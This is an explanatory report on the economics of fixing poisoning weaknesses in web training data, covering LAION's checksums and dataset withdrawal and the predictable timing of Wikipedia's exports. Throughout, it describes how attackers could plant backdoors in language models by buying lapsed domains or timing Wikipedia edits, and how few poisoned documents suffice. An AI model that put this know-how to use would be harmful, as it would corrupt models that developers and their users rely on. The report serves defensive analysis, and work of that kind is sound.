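# Why publishers of web training data do or do not fix known poisoning weaknesses

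## How training corpora are published and who bears the cost of poisoning

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers, the companies and research groups that train these models, give them most of this skill in a stage called pretraining. In this stage, an automatic procedure adjusts the model to improve its predictions across billions or trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words). A shorter stage, post-training, then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Image models learn in a related way from captioned pictures.

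Developers often check post-training data by hand, but nobody can do that for pretraining data, which comes mostly from the public web. Much of it passes through a few curators, organisations that collect or host content and publish it in bulk. They include three non-profits: the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia; Common Crawl, which copies pages from across the web and gives the copies away; and LAION, a German organisation that compiled some of the largest public collections of captioned images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could plant harmful material in ten popular datasets, and proposed fixes that cost little. A curator that adopts such a fix pays for it, while most of the benefit goes to developers and the people who use their models.

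### How web data reaches developers

Some curators publish only a list of links. LAION-5B, for example, consists of about five billion image addresses with captions. Storing the pictures would take several hundred terabytes, and republishing them could raise copyright and privacy problems. Every developer who wants the pictures has to download them from the original websites, sometimes years after LAION looked at them and often with a tool that a third party maintains. Two developers who download in different months can end up with different pictures.

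Other curators periodically publish an export, a bulk copy of a site's content. Wikimedia's exports are also called dumps. Everyone who downloads a particular export gets the same text, and fewer people copy the live site page by page. However, an export keeps whatever was on each page when it was copied, including anything an editor removed an hour later.

A broad crawl takes in far more than an export. Common Crawl's software visits pages across the web, stores what it finds and publishes the result periodically. Carlini and colleagues class crawls with exports because the curator of each holds the actual copy. But fixing a weakness is quite different for the two, because Wikimedia has an edit history and volunteer moderators for the pages in its exports, while Common Crawl has neither for the pages it copies, which belong to other people.

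*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and 100% of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents, but that figure probably understates its weight in training, because developers often train a model on the same Wikipedia text more than once. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data in an earlier corpus, which was used to train the open OLMo models.

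Responsibility for any one item can be hard to assign. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, distinguish the people who create data, the hosts who store it, the aggregators who define a collection and the users who train on it. When a dataset is a list of image links, these may be four different parties, and the host may not know that its pictures belong to a dataset. Wikimedia both hosts and aggregates the data in a Wikipedia export, so it at least has the means to act on what it publishes.

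### Data poisoning and the gaps it uses

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The aim may be as mundane as making a chatbot favour one brand of printer. This kind of poisoning affects every user who asks the relevant question.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen phrase or pattern, the trigger, appears. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because test questions do not contain the trigger.

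Split-view poisoning means changing what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it, so that later downloaders get different content from what the curator saw. An attacker can do this by registering a domain name that lapsed when its owner stopped paying for it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They proposed that curators publish a checksum with each link. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Several image datasets added checksums after the warning.

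Frontrunning poisoning means making a short-lived malicious edit just before a scheduled export copies the page. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but that is too late if the page has already been copied. The export's timetable was predictable enough to make this feasible. To defend against it, a curator can copy pages in random order, or hold recent edits back for a while and apply trusted reverts before publishing.

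Before this work, research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set and studied the effects. Lapsed domains and predictable exports let an attacker do this reliably. Broad crawls are less certain to pick up an attacker's material, but they offer more places to put it, since almost anyone can post on the web, including in the comments on other people's sites.

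### How much poison an attack needs

The value of fixing a weakness depends on how much of the training data an attacker must poison. If a successful attack required poisoning a tenth of the data, a curator could ignore a weakness that exposed one page in a thousand.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch, in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then put each model through clean post-training and looked for four planted behaviours, three of which survived. On a trigger, models produced gibberish, in some cases for every prompt, or repeated the text they had received, which could expose private instructions. Without any trigger, they tended to favour the attacker's choice in comparisons of products and facts. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful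 requests failed, apparently because they never learned from so little poison to give a coherent harmful answer. The gibberish attack still worked when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001%.

Whether an attacker could poison 0.1% of a training corpus depends on its curators. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of the OLMo data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of that data, and an earlier estimate held that well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. By these estimates, one weakness at one curator would let an attacker insert enough text for all three attacks.

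Measuring poison as a percentage of training data makes large models look safer than they may be, because developers train larger models on more data, so the same percentage requires more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured the number of documents instead in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The poison was again designed to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter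 model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

The two studies are more consistent than they look from their headline numbers. In the Zhang experiment, poisoning worked with a million tokens (0.001% of 100 billion) but did not clearly work at the next level down, 100,000 tokens. The later study's 420,000 tokens fall between those amounts.

The evidence for the 250-document figure is limited, however. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. When they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German on a trigger, success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour. Current commercial models are also far larger than 13 billion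 parameters.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a more dangerous behaviour. The study tested whether poisoning the pretraining data alone could make a model trained as an agent run a harmful command on a computer. It could when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest, with 600 million, did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the largest model's figure dropped to 10.5%. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. Those short documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the quantity that had reliably produced gibberish.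 A similar amount of poison is thus much less effective when the behaviour is complicated and has to outlast post-training.

The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tried. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over its rival, found that post-training left about 40% of the effect in place in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in one with 709 million. The studies tested different behaviours and model sizes, so neither result refutes the other, and neither establishes what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

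A separate question is how far poison degrades a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, did not test backdoors. They corrupted a share ε of the training tokens, generally a larger share than attack studies use, and measured Δ, the relative rise in the model's perplexity (a score of how badly it predicts clean text). The results fitted a power law:

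Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Both the constant C and the exponent a rose with model size. If the training objective changed smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, the exponent would generally be 2, because a small shift away from an optimum changes the objective roughly in proportion to the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. In a simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, the exponent falls below 2, and in some conditions below 1. A lower exponent makes a partial fix less effective, since halving the poison removes three-quarters of the damage when the exponent is 2 but less than half when it is below 1.

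Backdoors seem to depend more on whether the number of planted documents passes a threshold. Taking the Souly result at face value, a fix that cut an attacker from 10,000 planted documents to 1,000 would change little, whereas one that cut the number from 300 to 100 could stop the attack. A curator deciding on a fix would need to know whether it would bring the attacker below the threshold, but nobody has measured the threshold for most behaviours. Anthropic added in its own account of the study that attackers were already limited more by access to data that developers would actually use than by the number of documents they needed. Curators control a good part of that access.

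### Who pays and who is protected

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that insecurity comes from bad incentives at least as much as from bad technology, and that problems arise when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails. His main example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Because American banks bore the losses, they spent more carefully, and they had less fraud despite spending less on security. Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would pay $100 for software to protect their own computer would hardly pay $1 to stop it being used in attacks on Amazon. Economists call such a side effect an externality,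 a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party making the decision. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compared insecure machines on the internet to air pollution, and recalled the legal principle that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk.

It is not obvious who is best placed to prevent the poisoning of training data. A curator can fix a weakness once for everyone who downloads the data. Developers can filter what they receive, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that standard filters barely distinguish published sets of poison from clean text. Developers can also restrict what a finished agent may do, and Hu and colleagues regard checking commands before they run as the more practical defence. That helps against harmful commands, but not against a preference planted in a chatbot.

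The curator's own decision comes down to a short inequality. Let H be the expected harm per year, added up over everyone, that a fix would prevent, and s the share of it that falls on the curator. Let P be any payment the curator receives for making the fix, R the gain to its reputation, and C the yearly cost, including staff time and any loss of usefulness in the data. A self-interested curator makes the fix when

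s × H + P + R > C

Suppose a hypothetical fix costs $200,000 a year and would prevent $500,000 a year in expected harm, of which 5%, or $25,000, falls on the curator. The fix would have a net benefit of $300,000 a year overall, but the curator would lose $175,000 a year by paying for it. Leaving reputation aside, the curator would make the fix only if others contributed more than $175,000 a year.

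The developers are the obvious contributors, but they have a similar problem among themselves. If the other $475,000 of harm fell equally on ten of them, each would stand to lose $47,500, so none would pay the whole shortfall alone. Any four could share it and still come out ahead, but each would prefer that four others did, since a published dataset protects developers whether or not they paid.

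A curator who bears only a small share of the harm may still pay for a cheap fix. If the fix in the example cost $10,000 instead of $200,000, the curator's own $25,000 share would justify it without payment from anyone else. In practice, though, the expected harm, H, is largely guesswork. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote in 2023, and a curator who thinks an attack improbable will set H close to zero.

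The value of one curator's fix also depends on what other curators do. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. Training data is similar when an attacker needs a few hundred documents and does not care where they come from. If Wikimedia secured Wikipedia's exports while another route stayed open, the attacker could use that route, and the fix would prevent less harm than it appeared to. The analogy is imperfect, because some routes are more reliable than others and developers give some sources extra weight, but the other open routes still lower the return on any one curator's spending.

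Non-profits may also act from mission or a sense of duty, which the inequality leaves out. It could include these motives by giving some weight to other people's losses. If the curator in the example valued each dollar of harm to others at 40 cents, the fix would be worth another $190,000 to it, enough that it would make the fix without being paid. But a sense of duty to readers may not extend to people who use the exports. Wikipedia's volunteers already clean up the page that readers see, usually within minutes, and a poisoned sentence that survives only in an export does no harm to someone reading Wikipedia on the web.

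## Image datasets that added checksums after a warning

Unlike Wikipedia, which exists mainly for its readers, large image datasets have hardly any users except people who train models, so their curators had good reason to take a warning about poisoning seriously. Carlini and colleagues warned the curators of ten such datasets, and six added checksums. The protection is optional, and a user who turns it on can lose more than half of the images.

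### What lapsed domains exposed

All ten datasets were lists of links to pictures. Three of them, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, label each face with the person's name, usually a celebrity's. The other seven pair pictures with captions from the web pages where they appeared. Someone who registers a lapsed domain can change the pictures it serves but not their captions, which stay as the curator published them.

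The researchers looked up every domain in the ten lists in May and August 2022 and counted a domain as expired only if every lookup failed. The share of images that had been hosted on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in the English part of LAION-5B to 6.48% in PubFig, which dates from 2010. Not all of these domains were for sale, but control of 0.01% of the images would have cost $60 a year or less in the other eight datasets too.

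Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M, a list of 747 million captioned images, was already vulnerable when it came out on 30 August 2022. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it that day for $1,000. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

An attacker who buys a domain can only affect people who download the dataset afterwards, so the researchers checked whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, about 15 million a month, without serving any images. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests to those domains. They found more than 800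 downloads in six months, all of which an attacker could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because the test missed anyone who spread a download over several addresses. It also missed people who downloaded only some of the images, which is how the billion-image datasets are mostly used.

They also tested whether replacing pictures but keeping their captions would affect a model. They trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with descriptions, on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. In 60% of cases, the model then labelled a chosen picture as the wrong object. In a second test, they tried to make the explicit-image filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, reject a harmless picture, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. For comparison, an attacker could have bought control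 of about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M for $60 a year, but would have needed ones with suitable captions.

Nobody seems to have carried out a real attack of this kind. The researchers searched for domains that had both changed hands and begun to serve different images. In CC3M, a Google dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none. The second search was less thorough, because nobody had kept the original image files and the researchers inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed images. The domains they inspected included the 700 with the most changes, so a large attack before August 2022 is unlikely, but they could have missed a small one.

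### Publishing checksums and checking them

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack worked only where standard integrity protection was missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The fix was therefore an ordinary precaution that curators could have taken years earlier.

It works as follows. When the curator collects an image x, it computes a checksum

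h = H(x)

and publishes h beside the link and the caption. H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to make a different file produce the same checksum. Later, a user downloads whatever the address now serves, x′, and computes H(x′). If the result equals h, the file is the one the curator saw, and the user keeps it. Otherwise the user throws it away.

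Checksums help only if someone compares the downloaded images against them. PubFig and FaceScrub came with checksums before the warning, but their curators supplied no download tool. The researchers looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the checksums. The one for PubFig required users to run the check as a separate step.

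Most people download the larger datasets with a single free tool, *img2dataset* (2021), which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Its developer, Romain Beaumont, also helped to create LAION's datasets. The researchers wrote an option for the tool to verify checksums and suggested checksums to every curator. They also put backup lists of checksums on Google's cloud storage for datasets whose original or nearly original files they had. CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B then adopted checksums.

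The table shows what Carlini and colleagues reported in the 2024 revision of their paper. They added the last three datasets after the first version appeared in 2023.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Checksums of the image files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | Yes, before the warning |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | Yes, before the warning |
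| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | No |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | Added after the warning |
| CC12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-5B (three parts) | 2022 | 5.9 billion | 0.29% to 0.55% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | No, only a tolerant "perceptual" code |
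| MMC4 | 2023 | 375 million | 0.14% | No |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | No |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | No |

Adding checksums took the curators little time or storage. The documentation of *img2dataset* describes a download of all 5.8 billion LAION-5B images that took seven days on ten machines and filled 240 terabytes. The tool computes a checksum for each image by default during the download, so even if LAION had to download everything again, the job would have taken about ten machine-weeks. A SHA-256 checksum is 32 bytes long, so the full list would occupy about 190 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space the images need.

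Google, which develops image models itself, did much of the remaining work. It employed five of the paper's nine authors, who helped to find the weakness and provide the fix. It had also published CC3M and CC12M, so for two of the six datasets the warning came from inside the curator's own company. The adoption rate is therefore weaker evidence of how curators respond to warnings from outsiders. LAION's response is better evidence, since LAION was independent of the researchers and acted on the warning. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor LAION mentions any payment for doing so.

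It is unclear which checksums LAION published. The paper lists SHA-256 for all six datasets, but LAION (2024) describes its LAION-5B checksums as MD5 and SHA1, and the *img2dataset* documentation gives MD5 as the checksum to check for LAION-5B. Both are older functions, and it is now feasible to construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum. This could help someone whose own picture was in the dataset from the start, because they could have prepared a harmless version and a harmful one together, but it does not help someone who buys a lapsed domain and has to match a stranger's picture.

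LAION assembled LAION-5B in 2022 but computed the checksums in March 2023. A checksum confirms only that a file matches the one the curator used to compute it. If LAION worked from a fresh download, any picture that someone had already swapped received a valid checksum. Users also have to trust the list itself, since anyone able to tamper with it could replace the checksums along with the links. Carlini and colleagues suggest public records, like those that exist for the certificates of secure websites, that would let users confirm they have all received the same list.

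### What strict checking discards

Most changes to images on the web are benign. Websites recompress, crop or resize images, or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the checksum. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect using the original CC3M files, which Google had kept from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original checksums. A user who discarded every mismatch would have lost the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online, and kept a third of the original dataset.

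Nearly all of that loss would do nothing for security. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled roughly 2,600 CC3M images. The researchers found no attack, but even if someone had poisoned all of these images, strict checking would have discarded about 700 harmless images for each poisoned one.

Images can change quickly even in younger datasets, though these should lose fewer than CC3M, which was five years old by then. In LAION-400M, the researchers counted 175 million changed images, about 43% of the list, five months after the version they used as a baseline. They did not have the original files and had to rely on a similarity score, so this percentage is not directly comparable with the one for CC3M.

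Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, are useful for spotting accidental changes to images but do little against deliberate substitution. A perceptual hash is a code based on what a picture looks like, not on the exact contents of the file, so a resized copy gets the same or nearly the same code as the original and the user can keep it. An attacker can exploit this tolerance by adjusting a poisoned picture slightly until its code matches the original's. Earlier research had already broken several perceptual hashes in this way.

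A more selective check might reject a picture only if both the file and the domain's owner had changed. The researchers used roughly this test when they searched for past attacks, and it flagged one domain in CC3M instead of most of the dataset. To apply it to a list like LAION-400M, however, a user would need reliable ownership records for several million domains. The test would also miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying it. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defending against these attacks without losing a lot of data will need new ideas.

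Checking remains voluntary, which is understandable given these costs. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION made the LAION-400M checksums optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one." In the current version of *img2dataset*, 1.47.0, the checksum comparison is off unless the user asks for it. The documentation offers it to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. The tool also could not simply check every list by default, because the user must specify which column contains the checksums and which function produced them, and these differ between datasets.

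The tool's maintainers did, however, accept losing some data by default to protect artists and site owners. Unless the user overrides the setting, the tool skips any picture whose website sends a signal refusing its use for AI. Artists and site owners had been publicly objecting to the use of their work, but no comparable group was demanding protection from poisoned pictures.

The decision inequality in the previous section includes lost usefulness among the drawbacks of a fix for the curator. LAION avoided most of these drawbacks by making the check optional. It spent some computing time to publish the checksums, and each developer could then decide whether to discard the images that failed the check. A developer who does so is certain to lose training images, in exchange for protection against an attack that nobody has yet observed. It is unknown how many developers use the check.

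### Datasets that came out after the warning

Two of the original ten datasets, VGG Face and COYO-700M, still had no cryptographic checksums in 2024. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which appeared after the first version of the paper, had none either. MMC4 and OBELISC are collections of web pages that alternate text and pictures, and RefinedWeb is a corpus built for the Falcon language models. Carlini and colleagues found that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.01% or 0.02% of the pictures in each of these three. That is less than in most of the older datasets, but the share will tend to grow as more domains lapse. The curators could still add checksums, but these would be fully reliable only if someone had kept the original files.

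*DataComp* (Gadre et al., 2023) introduced CommonPool, the largest of the new datasets, two months after the warning. CommonPool lists 12.8 billion captioned images and includes a SHA-256 checksum for each one, which the paper describes as a "safeguard for data poisoning". Adding checksums was therefore feasible at more than twice the scale of LAION-5B, provided that the curators computed them while already downloading the images for other reasons.

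Ignorance of the problem does not fully explain why the other datasets lacked checksums, because at least some of the people behind MMC4 knew about them. Samir Gadre, the first author of *DataComp*, also co-wrote MMC4, which appeared in the same month. Ludwig Schmidt, another MMC4 author, had discussed datasets and defences with Carlini and colleagues, who thank him in their paper. Not everyone on a large joint project decides how to publish the data, and the person who prepared the MMC4 files may never have considered adding checksums. Still, adoption appears to have depended on who built each list, since no common standard required checksums.

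CommonPool's curators also influence what users do through its download script, which automatically blurs faces to protect the people in the pictures. *DataComp* reports that blurring barely affected the resulting models. In one comparison, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from 28.7% to 28.2%. A protection that reduces accuracy so little is easy to impose on everyone, whereas a strict checksum comparison could make users discard a large part of an ageing dataset.

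Curators still publish datasets as lists of links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of the personal information in CommonPool, describes a dataset that is still published as a table of addresses, captions and checksums. Each new download is therefore exposed to lapsed domains again unless the user compares the checksums.

### The withdrawal and re-release of LAION-5B

In December 2023, nine months after LAION computed checksums for LAION-5B, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media put the total at 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. Checksums could not have prevented this, because they show only whether a picture has changed since the curator recorded it. A user who checked every file would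 still have kept the abuse images.

LAION reacted far more drastically to the report than it had to the poisoning warning. On the eve of the report's release, it told the Associated Press that it was temporarily removing its datasets (Fortune, 2023). It took down LAION-400M, LAION-5B and all the derived datasets it knew of and could reach, and urged anyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links. In its notice, LAION (2023) cited a zero-tolerance policy on illegal content. It also mentioned a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner and stated that such material must be deleted immediately under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

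The clean-up lasted until 30 August 2024. LAION could not open the suspect links to check them, because the pictures might be illegal to view or hold. Instead, it used the checksums it had computed in March 2023 to defend against a poisoning attack that nobody had observed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection both maintain lists of checksums of known abuse images. LAION compared its own checksums with 16.2 million entries from these two organisations and with further lists from Thiel.

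The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the British list 18 and Thiel's list 1,714. The lists overlapped, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. LAION regards 2,236 as an upper limit on the known abuse images that were still reachable, because many of the links were probably dead. The figure excludes any abuse images that none of these organisations had identified.

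While the work was under way, Human Rights Watch (2024) also complained that it had found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, some with details that made the children easy to trace. The photos were legal, and LAION judged that many of the reported links contained no sensitive information. It still removed all the links that matched, and Human Rights Watch confirmed the removal.

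The new version, Re-LAION-5B, still lists about 5.5 billion images. LAION also removed other material, using an automatic score for how likely a picture is to be explicit. One edition drops about 65 million links, or 1.1% of the original, that had both a high score and suspicious keywords. A stricter edition drops about 176 million, or 3%. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete whatever is missing. The wider cuts were also meant to keep this comparison from serving as a guide to illegal pictures, by hiding the few thousand suspect links among millions of ordinary ones. People who want the new dataset must state their affiliation and agree to conditions of use.

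LAION now says the checksums guarantee that no unknown picture can enter a training set built from the links. That holds only for users who compare their downloads against the checksums, and *img2dataset* still leaves this check off by default. LAION could have used the clean-up to urge users to check, but its recommendations focus on abuse material and on moving to the new version.

LAION had no control over models that developers had already trained on the old data. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the clean-up and said the next step was to withdraw "tainted models". An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, remained easy to download until the week of the re-release, when the New York company Runway ML removed it.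 Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models.

Carlini and colleagues had written to the curators about the poisoning weakness and offered a remedy. In contrast, LAION complains that it heard about the abuse images from Bloomberg, one day before Stanford's report came out, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. LAION says it could have removed the links sooner if it had been told earlier. Yet the publicity probably made a quiet or partial response impossible.

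Non-profit and academic groups again bore the costs. LAION, which describes itself as a non-profit with limited resources, credits Stanford, Human Rights Watch and the two child-protection organisations with helping, but names no company that trained on the dataset. It acknowledges that industry often uses such open datasets, but intends its own for research and strongly advises against using them in industrial settings or to build products. That advice leaves companies responsible for what they do with the data, but gives LAION no income from them to maintain it.

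Several things could explain why LAION added only an optional checksum column after the poisoning warning but withdrew everything over the abuse images. The abuse images were real, while the poisoning was hypothetical. The law required LAION to delete the images, and LAION mentions no legal duty concerning the checksums. Keeping the dataset online would also have damaged LAION's reputation, whereas few people outside the field would have noticed a missing checksum. In the decision inequality, this means much more of the harm from the abuse images fell on LAION.

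The remedies also differed in how much data users lost. Removing 2,236 links cut the dataset by 0.00004%, and even the stricter edition lost only 3%, far less than the 62% that strict checking would have removed from CC3M. A curator would find the smaller losses much easier to accept, whatever the law required. But LAION took the whole dataset offline before it knew how small the final loss would be, and kept it offline for eight months. The small loss cannot explain that decision, so the main reason was probably legal and reputational pressure.

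## The predictable timing of Wikipedia's exports

Checksums cannot protect Wikipedia's exports from frontrunning. Wikimedia publishes an MD5 checksum for each export file so users can confirm that their download is complete. But if a page contained a malicious sentence when Wikimedia copied the page, the sentence is part of the file, and the checksum will match. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed changing how and when pages enter the export. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Wikimedia does not seem to have announced a decision on either proposed fix.

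### Why bulk users take exports

On Wikipedia's database download page, volunteers ask people not to use a crawler to collect large numbers of articles. Wikipedia has to convert each article from its own markup into a web page, so a fast crawler can slow the site down for everyone. The page includes a sample message to the operator of a blocked crawler that had been requesting up to 50 pages a second. The message suggests waiting at least a second between requests. At that rate, copying the whole site would take several weeks. People can instead download the current text of English Wikipedia as a single compressed file of about 19 gigabytes.

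Crawlers are expensive to serve because they request obscure articles as well as the popular ones that human readers tend to want. Wikimedia staff explained in a 2025 op-ed in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, that regional data centres keep copies of recently requested articles. A request for any other article has to travel to a core data centre, which costs much more.

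Developers have long followed the advice to use exports. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential Google language model from 2018, and that BERT's creators recommended downloading the latest export. NVIDIA still offers developers a tool that finds the export for a given date, downloads it, extracts the articles and converts them to plain text. NVIDIA describes no step that checks whether an editor later reverted an edit in the file.

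People other than developers use the exports to make backups, run mirror sites, search for articles that need maintenance, or read Wikipedia offline with programs such as Kiwix. Any change to the exports affects them too.

### How an outsider could estimate the timing

In 2022, Wikimedia started a new export of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and published live progress reports. It divided the articles into blocks by page number, and several processes worked through the blocks in parallel, each in numerical order. The export took nearly a day. The pace hardly changed from one export to the next, so a process that reached a page six hours into one export would reach it at about the same point in the next. An outsider who knew the starting time could therefore estimate when Wikimedia would copy a particular page. A revert made after that moment would change the live site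 and the next export, but not the current one.

Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ* describes the export as two steps. The software first lists the page versions to include, without their text. It then fetches and compresses their text, which takes most of the time. A revert made after a page's version is listed would be too late to change the export, even if the second step had not yet begun.

### What the researchers measured

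Carlini and colleagues considered it unethical to test the weakness by vandalising pages and timing the response. They made no edits and worked only from exports and public edit histories, accepting that the results would be less accurate.

Researchers first estimated when Wikimedia had copied each page in a past export. The exact times were not public, but the edit histories narrowed them to within 27 minutes on average. The researchers used these estimates to predict the times in the next export, and most predictions came within about 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed for it. Allowing for both errors, they concluded that an attacker could, on average, time an edit to within about an hour of the copying.

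To find out how long vandalism lasts, the researchers examined every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by standard phrases in editors' comments. They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, and on that assumption about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. The true delays were probably longer, because editors sometimes remove older vandalism.

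They then combined the two sets of results. A malicious edit fails if the attacker makes it after Wikimedia has copied the page, or so early that somebody reverts it before the copy. Where the copying time was uncertain, they assumed the earliest possible time when checking whether an edit came too late, and the latest possible time when checking whether it would be reverted first. On these pessimistic assumptions, if an attacker had edited every page, 6.5% of the edits would still have ended up in the export. This is much lower than 32% because the calculation counts nearly every doubtful case as a failure.

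The 6.5% is therefore a success rate for individual edits, and nobody could realistically edit every page. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans the addresses of persistent vandals, and Carlini and colleagues say these measures would probably keep an attacker well below that figure. The earlier calculation that an attacker could poison 0.27% of the OLMo data relies on the same 6.5%, so it also assumes an attack on the whole encyclopedia at once. Even placing the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor would take nearly 4,000 edits at this rate within about a day, which would be hard to hide.

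The researchers also chose the best timing for the attacker with hindsight, which raises the estimate slightly. But they allowed only one attempt per page, which lowers it, because a persistent attacker could repeat an edit after a revert. The estimate is good enough to show that the weakness was real, but not to determine how much poison a particular attacker could have inserted.

In the same analysis of 35 other language editions, the success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to export and change less between exports, so their timing is more predictable. Some of the lowest figures, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may be misleading. Editors there make fewer changes, so the edit histories contain less evidence of when Wikimedia copied each page, and the pessimistic assumptions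 exclude more cases.

The results for other languages matter because models often have less text from outside Wikipedia in those languages. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. An edition with few editors may therefore be both easier to poison and more important to a model than English Wikipedia.

### Copying pages in random order

The simpler of the two proposed fixes is to copy the pages in random order. An attacker could still know when an export began, but would have to keep a malicious edit in place until the software reached the page.

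Suppose an edit stays up for D hours and Wikimedia spreads the copying evenly over T hours. If the attacker makes the edit at the start and D is less than T, the chance that Wikimedia copies the page while the edit is there is

D / T

Carlini and colleagues estimate that vandalism on English Wikipedia takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. If an export were spread over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being included, so nearly 90% of the vandalized pages would be exported without the malicious edit. But half of all reverts come within about five minutes, and an edit that lasted only that long would have a 1 in 288 chance of being included, compared with an even chance for one that lasted 12 hours.

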